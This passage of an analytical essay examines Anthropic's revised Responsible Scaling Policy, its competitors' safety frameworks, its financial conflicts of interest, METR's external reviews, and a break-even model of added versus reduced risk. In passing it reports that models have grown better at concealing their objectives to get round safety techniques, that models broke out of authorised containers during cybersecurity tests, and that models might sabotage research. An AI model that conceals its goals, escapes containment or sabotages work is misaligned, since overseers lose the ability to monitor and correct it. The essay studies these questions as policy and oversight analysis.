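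In August, Anthropic did not think the threshold had been met. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reported that the company thought its research was significantly faster with AI than without it, but not yet twice as fast. *AI hallucinating misleading information* (2026), a post on LessWrong, noted that the capabilities in the same report were already growing faster than linearly. The words "or expect" matter here because Anthropic could acknowledge the danger before it had measured a doubling, which is the right order for a warning.

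Meeting the threshold calls for more safety work but does not oblige Anthropic to stop. The work consists of ambitious research projects on security, complete records of AI development that AI can search for suspicious behaviour, systematic assessments of Claude's alignment, and internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the outsiders in its bounty programme. Risk reports must describe progress on all of this. Anthropic also plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review the reports, though its detailed rules require a review only when the redactions are significant or the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one.

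Some of this work may not be ready before automated research arrives. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic's first safety roadmap set targets of January 2027 for world-class internal testing and for "moving towards" the complete records, and July 2027 for a general improvement in security. In the same roadmap, Anthropic expected that automated research might arrive as soon as early 2027. Mowshowitz also objects that the planned measures mostly address misuse, theft and bad behaviour that a model already shows, and do little about the danger he considers central, that AI will improve so quickly that its developers lose control of it.

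Anthropic recommends much stricter standards for the whole industry at this threshold. A developer should be able to argue strongly that neither its own staff, including the chief executive, nor even a leading state could use or steal its models to cause a catastrophe. It should also show that its models don't have dangerous goals. The standard of evidence for this should be very high, because AI systems may by then be producing much of the evidence. Anthropic writes that it cannot unilaterally guarantee the safety of AI this advanced.

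It's unclear whether the two stricter commitments in the appendix now apply. They concern particular models that have crossed the threshold or soon will, but Anthropic based its statement on the general pace of progress. Even if a model qualifies, whether Anthropic must delay depends on what it knows about its competitors. It would have to delay if it had clear evidence that none of them was close, but OpenAI has repeatedly been close. It would also have to delay if it had strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, could make a strong case that the model was safe, and its own safeguards fell short of theirs.

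Under version 2.2, the consequences could have been far greater. That version had a similar threshold of about 1,000-fold growth in a year in the effective computing power behind the world's best model, against a historical average of about 35-fold. A developer of such a model would have needed, at a minimum, security against theft by states. Without it, Anthropic would have had to pause or use the exception in the policy's footnote. The two thresholds differ enough that Anthropic might not have crossed the old one by November, but the February rule change probably spared it a very hard choice within the year.

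### Rules at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta

OpenAI's safety rules, like Anthropic's, depend on what its rivals do. Its April 2025 Preparedness Framework allows the company to relax its safeguards if it confirms that another developer has released a comparably dangerous system without comparable protections. OpenAI must first judge that this would not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and keep its own safeguards stronger than that developer's.

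The last condition is a good one because it stops OpenAI from dropping all the way to the level of the least careful company. Anthropic's procedure has no exact equivalent, but it does promise to maintain Anthropic's present protections against chemical and biological weapons whatever its rivals do.

In 2025, Google DeepMind took a position in its framework that is close to Anthropic's present one. It argued that some safeguards benefit society much less unless every relevant developer adopts them, and that its own adoption of the framework's protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. Like Google DeepMind, Anthropic distinguished its own plans from its recommendations for the industry, but did so a year later and in much more detail.

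Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 reserves its most serious rating for models that would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. In the example of the attacker who can use any of five models, the first developer to offer the necessary help might cross that threshold, but the other four developers could say that their models enabled nothing new. Meta therefore wouldn't need an exception for its rivals' conduct, because the threshold already accounts for it.

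The companies set themselves less demanding requirements for benefits. Google DeepMind and Meta both wrote in 2025 that they consider their models' potential benefits alongside the risks, but neither had published anything comparable to Anthropic's risk reports when Williams and Freund looked in March 2026. Companies revise these frameworks often, so some of these rules may have changed since.

### The case for dropping the promise

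Holden Karnofsky led the work on version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, and had helped METR develop the original idea of such policies in 2023. He defends the new version in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He accepts that Anthropic gave people the impression that it would pause on its own, and considers giving that impression the mistake. He thinks responsible developers should not slow down when others won't.

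He denies that the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone would gain from cooperating but each is tempted to cheat. He argues that some developers not far behind the leaders would see a pause by Anthropic as an opportunity rather than a warning. If he is right, Anthropic couldn't bring about a general pause by pausing first.

Karnofsky also doesn't think that a pause by one company would alarm the public. He describes a "grey zone" in which a company can no longer show that a risk is low but can't show that it is high. Anthropic strengthened its protections against chemical and biological weapons in May 2025 because it had entered this zone. More than nine months later, after a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky expects that most people would think a company that paused in this zone was raising a false alarm.

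The old rule also created a bad incentive. Anthropic might have had to stop development if it declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, so its staff were under "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that no model had. Karnofsky doesn't think they made unreasonable calls, but he expects people to assess risk more honestly when a bad result doesn't automatically shut down their company. In November, Anthropic declared a threshold met before it had measured a doubling, which fits this prediction well.

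Karnofsky also argues that companies work hardest towards goals they can reach. The old policy got Anthropic to build better classifiers against biological weapons, which needed cooperation from many teams. But he saw no plausible way to achieve security against the most capable states within about two years except by pausing, potentially for years, and the goal was so distant that it stopped motivating anyone. Under the new policy, Anthropic publishes a roadmap of goals meant to be difficult but achievable.

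Williams and Freund at first disliked Anthropic's decision to drop the promise but later accepted it. They prefer dropping the promise and explaining why to either keeping it and falling behind or keeping it and using the exception. Using the exception would have given Anthropic a reason to argue that its marginal risk was small even when it wasn't. They still think that dropping the promise makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, though they had doubted that it would really have paused. They would have liked some extra commitments that would have demanded little of Anthropic, such as minimum spending on the goals in its roadmap.

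They also pointed out in March that if this is a collective action problem, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation. Anthropic did propose stronger federal rules in June, and Amodei called for companies to slow down together in September. The milder bill Anthropic circulated in October fits the argument much less well.

### Broken promises

Mowshowitz agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change rather than quietly break the rule later, but he objects that people had relied on the old promise. A commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that some people had based career decisions on that promise, expecting Anthropic to adjust its safeguards over time but not to remove the pause. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, writes that Anthropic employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company.

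Karnofsky replies that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what to whom. Hubinger says his old comment meant only that the policy clearly stated when Anthropic would pause, not that the policy would never change. This defence is weak, because a critic had asked when Anthropic would pause, and an answer that left out "unless we change the policy" was bound to mislead. Another employee, Drake Thomas, concedes that much of the original text and many of his colleagues' statements made the commitments look far more ironclad than they were, which he thinks showed poor judgment. He still considers version 3 an improvement.

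One can criticise Anthropic for breaking its promise and still defend the new policy. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but still wants to hold the company responsible for having made the promise. Breaking it mainly makes Anthropic's future promises less credible. The reliability of its commitments about competitors depends on its willingness to keep them when doing so becomes difficult, and it can revise those commitments too.

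Chris Painter of METR raised the more practical worry that, without a fixed threshold that stops development, there could be a "frog-boiling" effect, in which the danger rises slowly and no single moment alerts everyone to it. There was a small test of this in November, when Anthropic crossed what may be its most important threshold and announced it in a share filing, and no halt followed.

### An excuse that every developer can use

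Mowshowitz expects Anthropic to use its rivals' conduct as "a basically universal excuse" to proceed whenever stopping would require a large sacrifice. He has promised to admit publicly that he was wrong if Anthropic ever makes a serious sacrifice by pausing for a long time. Anthropic's pause in general releases is a step in that direction, but the company is still developing stronger models and using them internally.

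The deepest problem with this excuse is that every developer can use it. In the example with one attacker, all five developers can correctly calculate that their marginal risk is zero. All five continue, and the attacker keeps a 2% chance, which they could together have reduced to zero. Anthropic defines a marginal risk analysis as one that takes account of risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". But those risks are unavoidable only for a single company, and each developer helps make them unavoidable for the others.

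Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change by saying that it made no sense to stop if others were going ahead and "we're not actually contributing any additional risk to the ecosystem". He is right if Anthropic adds no risk, but that condition is hard to meet. It fails if Anthropic's own models might sabotage its research, or if rivals copy Claude or speed up in response to Anthropic's progress. A company can't show that it adds no risk just by pointing out that its competitors have equally capable models.

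The argument is therefore an acceptable reason for one developer not to stop alone when doing so would achieve little, but it is no reason to oppose stopping together. A developer that makes the argument sincerely should be willing to promise to pause if its main rivals do, since the promise would hardly constrain it if they refused. Karnofsky says he wouldn't want Anthropic to go ahead with high-risk systems when an industry-wide pause looked possible, but he doesn't want the company to commit itself in advance. Version 3.4 includes a promise to match competitors who can show that their models are safe, but no promise to join competitors who pause because they can't show this.

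## Who can check a company's claim to do more good than harm?

Anthropic judges for itself whether its work does more good than harm, and it would lose a great deal of money if it decided that its work did more harm. Any developer that assesses its own effect on the world has the same conflict of interest. The conflict gives outsiders a good reason to want somebody else to check Anthropic's answer, though it doesn't make the answer wrong.

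### What a negative answer would cost

Anthropic's spending commitments make it hard for the company to conclude that it should stop training stronger models. Its share filings show that revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was almost $17 billion, about twelve times the figure a year earlier (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). It had also committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing and infrastructure. That commitment equals about thirteen years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, so Anthropic needs to keep growing fast to pay for it.

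Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), dated November 17, proposed an offering of 801 million new shares at $70 to $78 each, which would raise $56 billion to $63 billion before expenses. Dario Amodei, who approves each risk report together with the Responsible Scaling Officer, is a co-founder. Many of the 200 or more employees who can read the unredacted reports presumably own shares too.

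Mowshowitz interprets the first filing to mean that Anthropic's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, and that the company is telling investors it will lose to its rivals if it fails. Anthropic also recommends some of its strictest safeguards for AI that can automate AI research. On this reading, its commercial future depends on doing one of the things it considers most dangerous.

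This can distort people's judgment even when they are honest. In ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, describes "echo chambers" in Silicon Valley where people "really think that what they're doing is for the good of humanity". An example from inside the company is the pressure Holden Karnofsky described, under the old Responsible Scaling Policy, to find that no model had crossed a higher threshold.

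### Public-benefit status, the Trust and disclosure

Anthropic's defenders can reply that its legal structure is meant to deal with this problem. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by its conduct and against its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

Directors of a public benefit corporation can consider more than the price when someone offers to buy the company. Speaking to ABC News, Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, contrasted this with the sale of Twitter. Elon Musk offered so much that Twitter's directors would have breached their duties by refusing, even if they had thought he was the wrong person to own it.

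This protects a board that wants to put its mission first, but does much less to restrain one that is mistaken about whether it is serving the mission. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue directors for failing to strike the balance, and the company doesn't need an outsider to certify that it has done any good. Experts told ABC News that Anthropic's arrangements give it wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society.

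The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a stronger check. Its trustees have no financial interest in the company, and they elect and can remove the directors who will make up a majority of the board. But the founders will together hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Mowshowitz thinks the Trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. In June, before the share filing became public, Fortune (2026) described a paper arguing that Anthropic's structure was better than OpenAI's, although a supermajority of Anthropic's investors had a "kill switch". The trustees' formal powers matter less than whether they would use them against a profitable plan. There is no public record of the Trust opposing either risk-benefit determination, which could mean that it agreed with both or that it is reluctant to intervene.

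Anthropic can also point to the money it gives away. According to ABC News, it has promised at least 5% of its shares to a fund for the public good, and the founders say they will give away four-fifths of what they own. In the third quarter it recorded $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching donations, without which its operating loss of $567 million would have been a profit. These pledges are a good answer to the accusation of greed but a weaker one to the conflict of interest, because the donations will be worth more if the share price rises, so a founder who wants to fund good causes still has a reason to want Anthropic to grow.

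Public disclosure is the remaining defence, and here the share filings helped where Anthropic's safety policy did not. A company that misleads investors can face lawsuits, so companies have a strong incentive to disclose bad news. On November 2, Anthropic warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, and eight days later it said that it had met it. Without the share sale, the public might not have found out until the next risk report, in early 2027.

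Anthropic also warned investors in the filing that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, for instance by concealing their objectives, and that this may make it less able to measure how well aligned they are (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*). That admission is important for anyone hoping to check the company's claims. But a securities filing is about what might hurt investors, so Anthropic doesn't have to show in it that the world is better off. Mowshowitz thinks the company used the filing to play down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety.

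In August, Greg Casar, a Democratic congressman, asked Anthropic to voluntarily answer questions about the three break-ins during its cybersecurity tests and release the logs. Anthropic replied but did not release them. In his second letter, Casar (2026) complained that the company hadn't said which models and what period its review of 141,006 test runs covered, or how often in the past year a model used internally had acted outside its authorised container. Anthropic had assured him that the safeguards on its commercial products would have prevented the behaviour. Casar answered that nobody outside the company could evaluate this "while you withhold the logs that would allow anyone to test it".

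He was right about that. There may be good reasons not to publish complete records of a successful attack, but Anthropic could show them to an outsider in confidence, and it promised to work with METR on an independent review.

### What METR examined and found

METR has done most of the published outside checks of Anthropic's risk assessments. Its first, *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the sabotage report on Opus 4.6, and it has since reviewed one section of the February risk report and two sections of the August one. In September, METR (2026) also summarised its tests of Claude Mythos 5.1 for the model's system card. The table shows how METR's access and freedom to publish have varied.

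| Published in 2026 | What METR examined | What it had to go on | Anthropic's control over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| May | Automated research, February report | A private supplement, written answers and earlier evidence | Could veto publication; redacted nothing |
| September | Research abilities of Mythos 5.1 | Scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire, one interview and ten business days with the model | Could review and edit |
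| October | Misalignment, August report | The internal version of the report only | Could veto or redact; redacted nothing |
| November | Automated research, August report | The private report and extensive internal data | Could redact non-public information |

METR's May review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, is the best example of what an outsider can add. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but found that the report did not contain enough evidence to establish this.

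Anthropic's older tests had become too easy, so it had relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The crucial question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the software around it. The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%. Employees who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as those who thought it was zero, so the survey could hardly show that the chance was very low.

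Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted them individually and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. Anthropic told METR that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR also objected to the survey's wording. Anthropic had told employees that their answers would help decide whether a higher safety level applied, and had asked in one table about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on anyone, though it saw only summaries of the follow-up conversations.

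METR's more basic objection was that Anthropic had asked only about full automation. Progress could still speed up enormously if AI ran all the experiments while people chose the direction of research. Later events supported this objection. In November, Anthropic met its threshold because of the pace of progress, not because its models could replace its researchers.

METR accepted the conclusion only because it had other evidence, including its own tests and the lack of any credible report, after months of customer use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a field of science. Anthropic was right, but partly for reasons it hadn't given. Its internal procedure, which included asking colleagues for critical feedback, had not fixed these problems before publication.

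In November METR found a different kind of fault in the August report. The public version put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this figure was more likely too high than too low, but that the true speed-up could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

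The public wording wasn't false, but it understated the acceleration. The policy's threshold applies at two, and METR thought the July models might already have crossed it. If METR had not read the private version, nobody outside the company could have known how close the private estimate was to that threshold.

None of these reviews covers the benefits. METR examined sabotage, misalignment and automated research, and said it had not reviewed the February sections on chemical and biological weapons. No other organisation appears to have published an assessment of the benefits section. Outsiders have therefore checked some of what Anthropic says about the risks, but readers have to trust Anthropic that the benefits are larger.

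### What the policy asks of reviewers

The rules for external review make this gap likely to continue. Under version 3.4 of its policy, Anthropic asks reviewers whether a risk report contains enough information to assess the risks, how strong its reasoning is, whether they disagree with its key claims, and how to reduce the risks further, but it doesn't ask about benefits. A reviewer could treat the risk-benefit determination as a key claim and dispute it. But Anthropic selects reviewers for their experience in testing AI for dangerous abilities, which doesn't help much in determining why OpenAI adopted a classifier or whether a faster Ebola report saved any lives.

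A full review is required only if a report covers a model that crosses the threshold for automated research and the public version is "significantly redacted", meaning that someone who read only that version couldn't meaningfully judge whether they agreed with Anthropic. The chief executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the Trust can each decide that a report meets this description, and the Trust can also request a review at any time. By Anthropic's account, neither of the first two reports covered a model past that threshold, so METR's reviews of them went beyond what was required. The third report may be the first to require a full review.

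The terms of a full review are good. The reviewing organisation can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and the reviewers can't be relatives, partners or housemates of anyone there. Reviewers receive the report with only legally necessary redactions, have 30 days to comment, and can publish any criticism that doesn't reveal confidential information. They also say whether they agree with the redactions in the public version. The main weakness is that reviewers get the report at about the same time as the board and the Trust, after the executives have approved it, so even a highly critical review would arrive too late to affect the decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider the report.

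METR meets the financial conditions more easily than a paid auditor, since it takes no money from Anthropic. But it depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its findings could invite another reviewer next time. Its criticisms suggest that this risk hasn't silenced it. It has also gained more freedom to publish. Anthropic could have vetoed the May and October reviews, but for the November work METR describes only a right to redact.

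That right can still matter a great deal, as the heavy redactions in the November assessment of acceleration showed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said that much of what Anthropic had removed was open to several plausible interpretations. Readers can see what METR concluded but can't tell whether they would have interpreted the evidence the same way, so they still have to trust METR, though that is better than having to trust Anthropic.

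### A judgment that others could test

Reviewers can do more with a number than with the statement that benefits outweigh risks. A simple calculation shows which numbers they would need.

Let *r* be the chance that other developers' AI causes a catastrophe in a world without Anthropic. Let *d* be the risk that Anthropic's own models add, and *a* the risk it adds by speeding up other developers. Anthropic removes as much risk as it adds if its research, example and influence reduce *r* by the fraction *x* = (*d* + *a*)/*r*.

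Suppose, for illustration, that other developers' AI has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that Anthropic adds 0.2 percentage points directly and 0.5 through acceleration. To break even, Anthropic must cut the other developers' risk by 0.7 points, from 10% to 9.3%, a 7% reduction. The table shows how the required reduction changes with the assumptions.

| Risk from others' AI | Added directly (points) | Added by acceleration (points) | Cut in others' risk needed to break even |
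|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 7% |
| 10% | 0.4 | 0.5 | 9% |
| 10% | 0.2 | 1.5 | 17% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.8% |
| 25% | 0.2 | 1.25 | 5.8% |

In this example, doubling the direct risk raises the required cut only from 7% to 9%, while tripling the effect of acceleration raises it to 17%. Anthropic's risk reports, and most of METR's reviews of them, are mainly about the direct risk, so if the true numbers are anything like these, the most careful work is on the smallest term in the calculation.

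The last two rows use the top of Amodei's range for the chance that AI destroys humanity, which Nolan gives as 10 to 25%. If AI is more dangerous, Anthropic has more risk to reduce, which would make it easier to justify, but speeding AI up is probably more dangerous too. In the final row, acceleration adds the same proportion of the others' risk as in the first row, and most of the advantage disappears.

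Anthropic would break even if it cut the risk from all other developers by 7%. If a law would halve that risk, Anthropic would have to make it 14 percentage points more likely to pass, or 34 points in the case where acceleration adds 1.5. A company could conceivably have that much influence over one bill, but nothing in Anthropic's record in California or Washington comes close to demonstrating it. Safety research and imitation by rivals would also count toward the cut, and everyday benefits such as medical uses would slightly reduce the cut needed.

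Some of the inputs are much easier to measure than others. Direct risk is the easiest because testers can examine the models and safeguards, but Anthropic expects this to become harder as the models get better at concealment. For most dangerous businesses, insurance prices also provide an outside estimate of the risk. They are unlikely to provide a useful estimate for AI, since Anthropic warns investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

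A company's effect on the speed of AI development is harder to check. METR measured how fast Anthropic is improving its own models, but we would also need to know how much Anthropic speeds up other developers, and how the lost time affects the chance of a catastrophe. There are only informed guesses about the risk from other developers, and they often differ by a factor of ten or more.

The reduction in risk from other developers is the hardest part to check, because it depends on what would have happened if Anthropic had not been a frontier developer, which nobody can observe. OpenAI might have published its safety framework three months later than it did, three years later, or on the same day. Even a perfect record of what every developer did would not settle which. Anthropic could also honestly overestimate its influence, since it sees when a rival adopts something Anthropic did first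 but not the discussions the rival was already having.

Anthropic could still make parts of the claim testable. For example, it could predict that two named rivals will publish comparable risk reports by a given date, and estimate how likely this would be without its efforts. A sceptical reviewer could record a competing prediction. Reviewers could also interview safety staff at rival companies in confidence about why those companies adopted a practice. None of this would produce a reliable figure for *x*, but if the predictions kept failing, Anthropic would have to lower its estimate in public. The determination should give a range for each input, because a claim that Anthropic cuts the others' risk by between 1% and 20% would be honest and show that the test might fail.

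### Informed judgments on both sides

People who have thought hard about the question still disagree. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained in a 2025 essay why he was leaving Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, to help shape Claude's character at Anthropic. He thought there was at least a 10% chance that the technology these companies are building will destroy humanity's future, and he didn't think Anthropic or anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He took the job anyway because he thought it was a good way to help.

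Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic is different from the decision to found it, because one more careful person might improve a company that the world would be better off without. Someone can therefore accept his reasons for joining and still think that *d* + *a* is larger than the benefits Anthropic provides. The same reasoning applies to the many other safety researchers who have joined, and joining gives them the same conflict of interest as the company.

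By contrast, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that a superintelligence built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. If they are right, a careful developer can't reduce the danger much by inventing better safeguards or setting a good example, because neither would be enough. It could help only by persuading governments to stop the whole race, and its own progress leaves them less time to do so. On this view, *x* is close to zero unless Anthropic campaigns for a halt, which it has never done.

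Other critics' objections don't depend on such a bleak premise. Andy Matuschak objects that founders, staff and funders all face incentives to accelerate, which would be true even if safety were fairly easy. His objection has become stronger since 2023 because Anthropic now has $895 billion of commitments to meet. These critics mainly think that *a* is larger than Anthropic admits, and that the company will stop acting on its good intentions when doing so becomes expensive.

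Mowshowitz constantly criticises Anthropic's strategy, but he was grateful for its August risk report because he had expected mistakes at least as bad as those it reported and had not expected the company to disclose them all. He added the condition that Anthropic isn't silently leaving out the worst. A reviewer with full access could check that condition much more easily than anyone could settle the argument between Carlsmith and Yudkowsky.
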